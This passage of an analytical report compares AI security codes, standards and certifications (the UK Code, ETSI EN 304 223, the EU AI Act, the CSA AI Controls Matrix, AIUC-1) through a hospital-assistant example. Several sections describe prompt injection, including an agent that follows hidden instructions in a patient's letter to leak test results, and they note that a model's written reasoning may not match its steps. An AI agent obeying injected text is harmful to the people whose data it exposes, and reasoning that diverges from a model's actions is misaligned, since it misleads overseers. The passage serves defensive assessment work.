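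The announcement of ChatGPT is a strange source to cite on access control. It was probably confused with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which has an almost identical label in the same reference list.

The mapping is good evidence of what experts recommend, but only weak evidence that the recommendations work. Garraghan acknowledged that many of them came from a narrow set of sources, including OWASP, MITRE, NIST and Google, and that several of these cited each other. He also found 23 reported vulnerabilities in AI products, of which fewer than 30% were security incidents. Only 7% of the reports had tested how well a remedy worked, and 40% offered no remedy. Mindgard stands to gain from demand for AI security, but the finding that few remedies have been tested does little to promote its services.

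### Thirteen principles

The mapping informed the draft of a voluntary code, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The consultation ran from May to August 2024 and drew 123 responses. The government reports that 80% supported its plan and that between 83% and 90% supported each of the draft's 12 principles. The UK government published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025 with 13 principles.

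The Code follows the mapping's citations closely enough to repeat a misspelling. Garraghan abbreviates the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, as "ESLA", and the Code does the same.

The Code divides its principles into 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, so its requirements apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow it. The table counts a provision as a requirement if it contains at least one "shall".

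| Phase | Principle | Requirements | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
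| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| | Total | 49 | 23 |

The Code is strictest about the supply chain and much looser about human oversight, testing and monitoring. For instance, organisations must keep logs and test a system before release, but the Code only recommends that they analyse the logs and use independent testers.

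Human oversight is also a recommendation, unless an organisation relies on it to control a risk. The organisation must then build and maintain technical measures that support the oversight. The hospital relies on a nurse to approve every reply, so this requirement would apply. If the hospital let the assistant answer patients unsupervised, the requirement would no longer apply, although the risk would be greater.

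### Who has to act

The Code gives duties to three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy one in their own infrastructure, and Data Custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One organisation can hold several roles. The hospital holds all three, because it trained the sorting model, runs the assistant and controls the patient records. The company that supplies the language model is a Developer. The Code also defines End-users and Affected Entities, mainly as people the other three should inform and protect.

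Naming the actor improves on Google's column headed "Who can implement". Some provisions, including the one on human oversight as a control, still address "Developers and/or System Operators", so the hospital and the model company would have to agree who is responsible for those.

The UK government gives indirect prompt injection as one reason why AI needs its own code, but none of the Code's 72 provisions mentions it. If a patient's letter contained hidden instructions, the closest provision would be the one requiring systems to be designed to withstand adversarial attacks. Nobody can meet that requirement if it is taken literally. Garraghan quotes NIST's conclusion that no known approach protects against all such attacks, and the Code itself accepts that AI systems will remain riskier even after an organisation has applied its controls. An assessor would therefore have to decide how much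 resistance is enough.

The provision on permissions is more useful to the hospital. It allows an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs to function, and an assessor can check whether the assistant can open any record other than the sender's.

### From British text to European standard

The UK government (2025) planned from the start to submit the Code to ETSI and later update it to match the resulting standard, and ETSI acted quickly.

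| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | The UK government publishes the Code |
| 23 April 2025 | ETSI announces TS 104 223, a technical specification |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223, a European Standard |
| 14 January 2026 | ETSI announces the publication of EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

ETSI (2025) counted 13 principles and 72 "trackable" principles in the specification, the same totals as in the Code. When the specification became a European Standard, its status changed more than its content, because national standards bodies have to adopt European Standards.

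ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of EN 304 223, keeps the British provisions with only small changes. Its definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", which makes little sense in a European standard. The main addition links the roles to those in the EU AI Act. A Developer can be a "provider", and a System Operator can be a "deployer", or a provider if it changes the system.

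ETSI changed the list of sources more than the requirements. The UK government had cited Microsoft under six principles and Deloitte under four. ETSI dropped both but kept Google, Cisco, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. It also corrected "ESLA" and cited the Preparedness Framework where the British label had pointed to the ChatGPT announcement. The provisions barely changed when ETSI dropped Microsoft, so citation counts are a poor measure of a company's influence on the standard.

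### One provision from source to test

Principle 8, on documentation, is the easiest to trace. Garraghan recommends documenting an AI system's data, architecture and prompts, along with security-relevant information such as the sources of its training data. He cites six publishers: OWASP, the World Economic Forum, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Cisco, Microsoft and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The UK government cites the same six, in the same order, under Principle 8. ETSI cites all of them except Microsoft.

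The provisions are much more specific than the recommendation. If a Developer trains a model on public data, it must document where the data came from, how it obtained the data and how the model uses it. The Code's reason is that people usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Another provision recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection. A Developer who hears that an attacker poisoned a certain page in March can then use the record to check whether the page is in the training set.

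The citations apply to the principle as a whole, so it is impossible to tell from them whether Cisco, the NCSC or a civil servant thought of recording the address and the time. The UK government presents the citations only as links to related publications, not as the origin of the text.

The requirement specifies an actor, an action and a record. It does not need to set a frequency, because the Developer can document each dataset at collection. Its weakness is that the precise part is only a recommendation, worded as "should". A model company could write that it had collected text from the public web by automated means and used it for training, then argue that it had met the requirement. That record would not help anyone find a poisoned page. The hospital might also never see it, since Developers only "should" pass their documentation on to System Operators.

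ETSI leaves the testing of its provisions to another document, TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, so the standard came out before its official test method and early assessors had to devise their own. For the provision on public data, an assessor could pick twenty items from the stored training data and ask for the record of each one. Sampling the records instead would miss items that were never recorded, just as sampling HITRUST's threat register would miss threats left out of it.

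ETSI has published a separate assessment specification, TS 104 008, which covers automated checks that continue while a system is in use. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that change through updates and retraining. That is a fair criticism of most certificates, including HITRUST's. However, TS 104 008 covers conformity in general, including quality and transparency, and isn't the test guide for EN 304 223.

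### What the EU AI Act accepts

The Code and the standard are voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes cybersecurity a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 15, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address poisoned training data, poisoned models or components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act sets no numerical threshold, and the right measures depend on the circumstances and the risks.

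The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, gave providers more time to comply by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The earlier date would apply to the hospital's sorting model if the hospital were in the EU and the model counted as emergency triage, which is a listed use.

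The easiest way to show compliance is to follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Mueck, 2026) explains that such a standard gives a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal lists it. Authorities then assume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show otherwise.

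EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one. Mueck, who chairs ETSI's board, distinguishes harmonised standards from ETSI's work for global use, and gives EN 304 223 as an example of the latter. EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists the directives and regulations connected with each standard, and the entry in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is "None". Following EN 304 223 may well improve a company's security, but it gives the company no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

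When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, the Official Journal had listed no harmonised standards for the Act's high-risk requirements, and their lateness was a main reason for the proposal. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote in guidance before the amendment passed that a European framework for AI conformity assessment was still under development. A supplier that claims a presumption of conformity today should be able to name the standard and give its Official Journal reference.

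Under Article 42 of the Act, a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme can also give a presumption of conformity, again only after the Official Journal has listed the scheme and only for the cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers. The HITRUST, Cloud Security Alliance and AIUC-1 certificates don't qualify because they come from private bodies outside those schemes. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't qualify by itself either, nor does a crosswalk to the Act, such as the one for the Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls.

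A private certificate can still save work. If the hospital had HITRUST's certificate, it could reuse its threat register, test results and logs as evidence for Article 15. But the hospital would have to show that this evidence met the legal requirement, and an authority could accept it but disagree with the assessor's conclusion.

### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

In the United States, NIST has been adapting two of its general security documents to AI. The first is SP 800-53, a large catalogue of controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays, which are selections of these controls adjusted for a particular kind of system, for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The hospital would need the first two. The second document is the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes. NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber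 AI Profile, which applies the framework to AI, in December 2025. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these directly concerns the security of the hospital's assistant. Neither project had produced a final document by then. NIST doesn't issue certificates for either, so a customer would still need someone to check a supplier's claim to follow one.

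## 2025 to 2026: The Cloud Security Alliance's controls and registry

NIST's AI drafts have no system for checking compliance, but the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, had one before it listed controls for AI. It publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of controls for cloud services, and runs the STAR registry, where suppliers publicly post their answers to questions about those controls. Microsoft 365 has had an entry there since June 2020. In July 2025 the Alliance extended its list to AI and called the result the AI Controls Matrix.

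### From the cloud matrix to the AI matrix

The first version of the AI Controls Matrix had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) describes the Cloud Controls Matrix as the foundation for the AI matrix. Seventeen of the domains come from the cloud matrix, including datacentre security, human resources and encryption. The eighteenth, model security, is new, and its 13 controls deal with threats such as poisoned models, stolen weights and unauthorised access to a model.

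Much of the matrix therefore covers ordinary security. HITRUST left such safeguards out of its AI requirements, whereas the Alliance put them in the same list as its AI controls. This gives a hospital one complete list, but it has to search that list for the AI controls. Several important ones are outside the model security domain. For example, the control on screening a model's input is under application security.

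The Alliance released version 1.1 in the summer of 2026 with 247 control objectives. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, writes that the Alliance also aligned the wording with the latest cloud matrix, but she doesn't identify the four added objectives. She lists the model security domain among the new features but notes that it dates from the first version. The update changed much less than Databricks' new version did that year.

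The Alliance attaches five attributes to each control, so that readers can sort a long spreadsheet.

| Attribute | What it records |
|---|---|
| Type | Whether the control is specific to AI, specific to the cloud, or relevant to both |
| Owner | Which company is responsible, or which companies share the responsibility |
| Architecture | The physical, network, computing, storage, application or data layer |
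| Lifecycle stage | Preparation, development, evaluation, deployment, delivery or retirement |
| Threat | Which of nine categories the control addresses, such as data poisoning, model theft or an insecure supply chain |

The owner attribute is probably the most useful. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) lists the roles as cloud provider, model provider, application provider, customer, and "orchestrated service provider", a company whose platform connects models to an organisation's other software. The hospital is the application provider for its assistant and the model provider for its sorting model. The neighbouring clinic would be a customer. HITRUST's certification leaves out the people who use a system, but the Alliance has written guidelines for customers too.

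The threat attribute is less helpful for the attack that worries the hospital most, because prompt injection is not one of the nine categories. Someone filtering the spreadsheet by threat has to look under a broader heading, such as model manipulation. Unlike HITRUST's three questions, the matrix's attributes do not produce a fixed list of requirements. Bregkou advises organisations to choose the controls that fit their role and systems, so they could choose too few.

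### Who wrote it and what they drew on

The nine threat categories come from an earlier document by the same working group, *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024). It lists about 70 authors, contributors and reviewers by name but doesn't give their employers. One contributor, Anton Chuvakin, later co-wrote Google's advice on agents' permissions. The working group's page, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls*, gives affiliations for two of the co-chairs, one at Italy's national cybersecurity agency and the other at DistributedApps.ai, a training and consulting business. Anyone could join the group, and the draft matrix was open for public comment until March 2025. The AI security company Precize reports in *Cloud Security Alliance's brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)* that the Alliance named it as a contributor.

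This shows that people from industry and government took part, but not which companies shaped which controls. The launch material names Okta, Zscaler, Deloitte Consulting and others because they signed the Alliance's AI Trustworthy Pledge, a set of general promises about responsible AI. Signing the pledge doesn't mean they wrote the matrix.

The acknowledged sources are public documents. Burke and colleagues name the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks as their main inspiration, alongside "numerous industry references". At the launch, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) listed four documents that the matrix supports: ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Germany's AIC4. It named no company framework. Google's or Microsoft's ideas may still have reached the matrix through individual contributors or through public documents that already included them. HITRUST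 published the passages it had matched to each requirement, so readers can look for such influence there. The Alliance's crosswalks show which documents resemble the matrix today, but this resemblance is not evidence of where a control came from.

### One control from the matrix to the registry

The input validation control, AIS-09, applies directly to the hostile letter. It requires an organisation to validate, filter, change or block input that contains attacks or other unwanted patterns, in line with its own policies and the law. The wording is almost interchangeable with that of Google's input validation control, and neither sets a frequency or requires a record that an assessor could examine.

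The next stage is the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire that turns the controls into yes-or-no questions. It has 320 questions for the 247 controls in version 1.1. For AIS-09, the hospital would in effect have to answer whether it screens what goes into its assistant. It would also explain how, point to evidence, and separate its own part of the work from the model company's, which is more useful to the clinic than the "yes".

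The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows an organisation to answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documents them with a plan and a target date for closing them. The hospital could answer "yes" while screening only typed messages, arguing that the gap was minor and planning to screen attachments by the spring. A clinic that only counted the "yes" answers would miss this gap, but it should find it by reading the explanation.

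The auditor's instructions are much more specific than the control. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) has six steps for AIS-09:

1. Verify that the organisation has documented processes for dealing with hostile input aimed at AI.
2. Verify the technical filters against such attacks, and confirm that the organisation keeps them up to date.
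3. Confirm that red teams periodically attack the system with realistic techniques.
4. Check that their reports are thorough and lead to improvements.
5. Verify that the organisation monitors how well the filters work.
6. Confirm that it reviews the filters in response to new threats and the red teams' findings.

The auditor should consider attacks in other languages and in media other than text. This is good advice for the hospital, since a filter that reads only typed English would miss instructions in a scanned letter or a message in Polish. But the guideline sets no threshold for how many attacks the filters must stop, and "periodically" could mean every month or every three years. An auditor could also complete most of the steps by reading the hospital's own test reports. The second step comes closest to a direct test, but even there the auditor decides whether to send a hostile letter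 or inspect the filter's settings. The 2025 draft of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* describes the steps as "not exhaustive or prescriptive", so two competent auditors could test the same filter quite differently.

The completed questionnaire then goes into the STAR registry, along with its date and the level the organisation has reached. The clinic can read it without asking the hospital for anything, which is an advantage over a confidential SOC 2 report.

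### What the two levels verify

STAR for AI, the registry's section for AI services, opened in October 2025 and has two levels. The amount of checking varies within each level as well as between them.

| Form | What the organisation provides | What someone else checks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The completed AI-CAIQ | No outside audit |
| Level 1 with a Valid-AI-ted badge | The same | Software scores the written answers |
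| Level 2 as launched in November 2025 | A scored AI-CAIQ and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Software scores the answers; a certifier has audited the AI management system |
| Level 2 under the documents of March 2026 | A scored AI-CAIQ and an independent assessment | An auditor assesses the matrix's controls as part of an ISO or SOC 2 engagement |

Level 1 is a supplier's declaration, although the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists the result as "STAR for AI Level 1 certification". No independent body has assessed the supplier, so the result gives a buyer less assurance than "certification" usually implies.

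Valid-AI-ted is the Alliance's automated scoring service. The version for ordinary cloud questionnaires uses a language model to check their quality, according to *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks* (Knowles, 2025). The version for AI questionnaires awards a badge if the answers are complete, clear and mature enough by the Alliance's benchmarks. This should catch blank or generic answers, but it can't catch a well-written answer about a filter that is no longer switched on, because the software doesn't check the system itself.

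Level 2 initially combined this score with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The two complement each other in principle, since ISO/IEC 42001 has little technical depth and the AI-CAIQ has plenty. But while an accredited certifier examined how the organisation managed AI, no independent person had to check its detailed AI-CAIQ answers against the actual system. The same badge therefore covered third-party assurance of the management system and a self-assessment of the security controls. The Alliance acknowledged that this was an initial version, for use while the industry learned more about AI risks and better assessment technology developed.

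The Alliance addressed the weakness in March 2026. Under its *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), certifiers assess an organisation against the matrix itself as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Its *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) adds a maturity model for scoring how well the organisation implements and manages groups of controls. Its *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) are for accounting firms that add the matrix to a SOC 2 report. This is an improvement because an outsider now examines the controls as well as the management around them.

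Organisations can now reach Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. Every route still requires a questionnaire that has passed the automated scoring. In *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, an auditor's comparison from August 2026, Colby (2026) still says that companies need ISO/IEC 42001 for Level 2. The route matters to buyers because a supplier that qualified through ISO/IEC 27001 may have a well-run security programme but no certified system for managing AI.

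### Microsoft 365 Copilot's listing

Microsoft and Zendesk, a customer service software company, were the first two organisations at Level 2. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced them on 20 November 2025, the day the level opened. Microsoft's entry shows that the registry is informative but needs careful reading.

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, has no entry of its own. It comes under "Microsoft 365", together with email, Teams, SharePoint and other services. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* has these components:

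| Component | Date | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on cloud controls | 14 October 2025 | Microsoft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 24 October 2025 | An independent certifier |
| AI-CAIQ, version 1.0.2 | 18 November 2025 | Microsoft, with automated scoring by the Alliance |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Announced 20 November 2025 | The Alliance, on the basis of the ISO certificate and the scored AI-CAIQ |

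Microsoft's own account is consistent with this. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025) lists the published questionnaires and reports the Alliance's finding that they meet its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". For the ISO certificate, Microsoft matched each control in the standard's annex to its existing practices for Copilot and published the result. None of this tests Copilot's resistance to attack. A customer who wants to know how Copilot handles hidden instructions in an email can look up Microsoft's answer on input validation, which is self-reported but more than most suppliers publish.

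The publicity made the result sound more thorough than it was. Zendesk's chief trust and security officer called the same designation "clear, independently validated assurance" of how the company manages AI. That is fair for the management system, which an ISO certifier had audited, but readers could easily assume it also covers the security controls. In late summer 2026, Microsoft's entry still showed the 2025 questionnaire and the original combination of components. A company that earns Level 2 today under the newer documents gets the same title for a more demanding assessment, so buyers should ask when a company earned the title and by which route.

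The registry also accepts certificates from other bodies. Anthropic and the AI company Sierra posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance announced that month, but such a certificate alone is not enough for Level 2. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, can appear in a listing on similar terms.

### How to read a crosswalk

The Alliance publishes crosswalks between its matrix and other documents. The simplest crosswalks only pair up items. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, for example, pairs the NIST control on managing user accounts with eleven of the Alliance's controls, ten on identity and one on logging. The pairing shows which controls are related, but not whether the eleven together meet the same requirements as the NIST control.

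The Alliance adds a judgement to each pairing. It goes through its own controls one at a time and decides how far the other document covers each of them. "No gap" means that the other document covers the control, "partial gap" that it covers some of it, and "full gap" that it has no counterpart. Bregkou's table of July 2026 gives the totals for all 247 controls:

| Other document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | No gap, as a share of 247 |
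|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 (Germany) | 210 | 34 | 3 | 85% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | 59% |
| AIUC-1 (second quarter of 2026) | 70 | 73 | 104 | 28% |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | 20% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its supplement on generative AI | 18 | 119 | 110 | 7% |

The top row means that AIC4 covers 85% of the matrix, not that the matrix covers 85% of AIC4. The two figures can differ widely. If a list of 10 controls and a list of 100 have eight in common, a table that starts from the short list would show no gap for 80% of controls, while one that starts from the long list would show no gap for 8%. Someone who has finished the short list and wants to know how much of the long one is left needs the second table.

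The 59% supports the claim that a company which already meets ISO/IEC 42001 has a good start on the matrix. Bregkou sometimes draws conclusions that need a mapping in the opposite direction, as when she uses the figure to argue that the matrix can serve as an "implementation bridge" for companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Those companies need to know which ISO requirements the matrix leaves out, and this table doesn't list them. Catteddu recognised the difference in 2025, when he promised "reverse mappings" to find gaps in the matrix itself.

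The 85% in the AIC4 row makes sense if it includes C5, the cloud catalogue that AIC4 extends. AIC4 alone could hardly match the Alliance's controls on datacentres or staff, and Bregkou describes the shared basis as cloud controls extended for AI. A supplier would therefore need both German reports, C5 and AIC4, before relying on that figure.

### Gaps that a document leaves on purpose

AIUC-1 has about twenty times as many full gaps as ISO/IEC 42001, yet Bregkou rates both "high" for alignment. Her reason is that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps are deliberate, in areas such as physical security, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. Without those 97, the comparison covers 150 controls. AIUC-1 has no gap for 70 of them, or about 47%, and a full gap for seven.

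If the clinic wants to know how well AIUC-1 covers AI-specific security, 47% is the fairer figure. The 28% figure is closer to the truth for a supplier with only an AIUC-1 certificate, because nobody has checked its datacentre or staff, even though AIUC-1 left them out intentionally. The seven remaining gaps are important despite being few. They include a specific control on prompt injection, safe file formats for models, and tests of the plan for responding to AI incidents.

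Bregkou says the gaps in the EU AI Act and NIST's documents are also expected, since neither was meant to be a catalogue of infrastructure controls. She doesn't say how many of their exclusions were intended, so the same correction isn't possible, but it wouldn't change the order. Even if every full gap in those two rows were deliberate, the no-gap share would rise only to 31% for the Act and 13% for NIST.

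The large middle column is harder to interpret because a partial gap might be a missing annual review, which the hospital could fix in an afternoon, or the absence of most of the control. Each control also counts equally, whether it concerns a policy document or the defence against prompt injection. The totals are good for estimating how much work remains, but planning that work requires the individual rows.

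### Reusing evidence

Crosswalks are meant to save work. A hospital with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could first look for existing evidence on the 145 controls with no gap, then add to what it has for another 97, and build only five from nothing. Without a crosswalk, it might treat all 247 controls as new and ask the same engineers for the same logs again. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* was likewise meant to help companies with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the matrix. The Alliance released the draft for public review, so outsiders could challenge doubtful matches. It says its mappings reduce duplication, which is plausible, but it gives no figure for the time saved.

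Crosswalks match wording, but similar words can lead to different tests. For example, the Alliance's control A&A-02 calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, and the Alliance's own documents support two readings of "independent". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommends assessors who are independent of the teams that develop and run the system, a description that a hospital's internal audit office could meet. Under the auditing guideline for the same control, the auditor obtains assurance reports such as SOC 2 and looks for attack tests by independent specialists. There is room for many more differences in meaning between standards that different organisations wrote.

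The results also depend on how strictly each publisher matches controls. HITRUST found counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 for only 12 of its 44 AI security requirements, or 27%. The Alliance found that the same standard fully covers 59% of its controls and lacks a counterpart for only five of 247, or 2%. Part of the difference must come from the lists, since the Alliance includes many controls on policies and governance, where ISO/IEC 42001 is strong. But the Alliance also has whole domains on datacentres, encryption and staff devices, so it is surprising that a standard with 38 controls in its main annex leaves so few unmatched. The Alliance probably accepts broader matches than HITRUST does. Each can reasonably choose its own rule, but percentages from different publishers' crosswalks aren't directly comparable.

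An assessor can still use a crosswalk to find evidence if they then check what the evidence covers. The Alliance's auditing guideline for A&A-02 sensibly includes this step. The auditor obtains the existing SOC 2 or ISO report and checks whether its scope included AI-specific risks. If the hospital's last SOC 2 report covered the portal's logins and backups but not the language model, the report would match the control's title but contain no information about the hostile letter.

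## 2025 to 2026: The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents

In July 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed American startup, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An AIUC-1 certificate covers how a particular agent behaves, including under attack, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix covers an organisation from its datacentre to its staff. AIUC also tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Critics object to this combination of roles more than to anything in the standard.

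### When the assistant can act

So far the hospital's assistant has only drafted replies, and a nurse has decided what to send. Suppose the hospital lets it work alone, with tools to open the sender's record, update the patient's address and post copies of medical letters. A patient attaches a letter that contains hidden instructions. The agent opens the record, changes the address to the attacker's and posts the latest test results there. It had permission for every step. An assessor with a checklist for systems that only answer questions would inspect the reply to the patient, which might look harmless, and could miss the disclosure.

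AIUC's *Response to Consultation* (2026) recommends judging the sequence of an agent's actions and their consequences as well as its final output. The company filed it with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC also argues that assessing only the underlying language model cannot establish whether an agent is under control. The system also includes the agent's tools, passwords, memory, spending limits and approval points. The same rented model could be fairly harmless in a drafting assistant and dangerous in one that issues refunds.

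AIUC suggests measuring an agent's exposure by the financial actions it can start, the largest sum it can move and how fast, the records it can open, and the time people would need to notice and reverse a mistake. In 2024, HITRUST's three questions did not cover these factors.

AIUC disagrees with Google about the value of logging an agent's reasoning. AIUC would rely on records of inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. It would treat the model's written reasoning as an unverified explanation, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took. AIUC's position seems right for an audit, since the log of the address change is good evidence regardless of the model's explanation. The written reasoning might still help an investigator find the hidden instructions.

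### Fifty-one requirements

AIUC sorts its requirements into six domains. The counts below are based on the 15 July 2026 release and exclude two retired requirements.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can open; keep different customers' data apart |
| Security | 10 | Test resistance to attack; filter inputs; keep agents within their authorised actions |
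| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope output; test before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers; restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; assign responsibility for changes; keep logs |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |

This is broader than HITRUST's certification, which leaves safety out. If the hospital's agent invented a dose, that would fall squarely within AIUC-1.

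Each requirement lists controls that an organisation "should" have and often others that it "may" have. "Should" marks a recommendation in the British code, but in AIUC-1 it evidently marks the mandatory controls, since AIUC describes human approval of sensitive tool calls, which is on a "may" list, as supplemental. In its filing, AIUC also treats at least five whole requirements as optional: flagging risky output for human review, monitoring the categories of risk, letting users intervene in real time, running a quality management system, and documenting the system for outsiders.

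AIUC-1 therefore guarantees much less human oversight than its length suggests. Its requirements for human review and user intervention are optional, as is the control that makes a person approve sensitive actions. The hospital could remove its nurse, one of the two safeguards in its risk register, and still qualify for the certificate if it met the mandatory requirements. There is a case for this design, because an agent that waits for permission at every step saves little work, and AIUC mentions value limits, dual control and automated monitoring as other ways to contain an agent. But a buyer who cares about human approval should ask whether the supplier adopted the optional approval control.

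AIUC-1 follows the same pattern with OWASP's three causes of excessive agency. For excess functions and permissions, it requires limits on the tools an agent may call, the data it may use and the actions it may take. For excess autonomy, it requires caps on the rate and value of an agent's transactions but lets the supplier decide whether to require human approval. A cap would protect a bank from an agent that issued a thousand refunds, but it would do little for the patient whose results went to the wrong address, because a single letter is enough to cause that harm.

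AIUC-1 suits an auditor better than most company frameworks. It sets a three-month interval for outside tests, access reviews, updates to detection rules and some other tasks, and usually requires a record. Its main weakness is that much of the detail consists of examples, so two suppliers can meet the same control with very different safeguards. Its requirement on resistance to attack also has no pass mark, such as a minimum share of attacks that an agent must withstand.

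### From gap review to certificate

According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, certification has three stages. AIUC's team first works with the applicant to close gaps in its policies, practices and technical safeguards. AIUC then attacks the agent to see whether it makes things up, follows injected instructions, leaks data, misuses its tools or produces harmful output. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

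Sensiba, another audit firm, puts the operational, legal, governance and technical evidence into one package and sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The hospital's package might include its rules on using patients' messages, minutes of a quarterly access review, the settings that restrict the agent's tools, and a sample of the tool-call log. Sensiba says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. This is more demanding than reading policies and would catch a filter that someone had switched off.

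The audit is annual and the technical tests are quarterly. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

The amount of testing is hard to judge from outside. Schellman describes thousands of adversarial scenarios, and Sensiba describes thousands of adversarial prompts before a certificate is issued. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests when its agent aIQ Capture passed in August. These figures may not conflict, since one test can use many prompts. KPMG did not report how many tests the agent failed at first or how serious the failures were, which would be much more useful to a customer than the total.

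KPMG describes itself as the first of the Big Four accounting firms to achieve the certification, but the certificate covers only one of its AI systems, aIQ Capture. KPMG names four earlier holders: Fin, for customer service; Harvey, for lawyers; and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. In November, the accounting software company BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" with a certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

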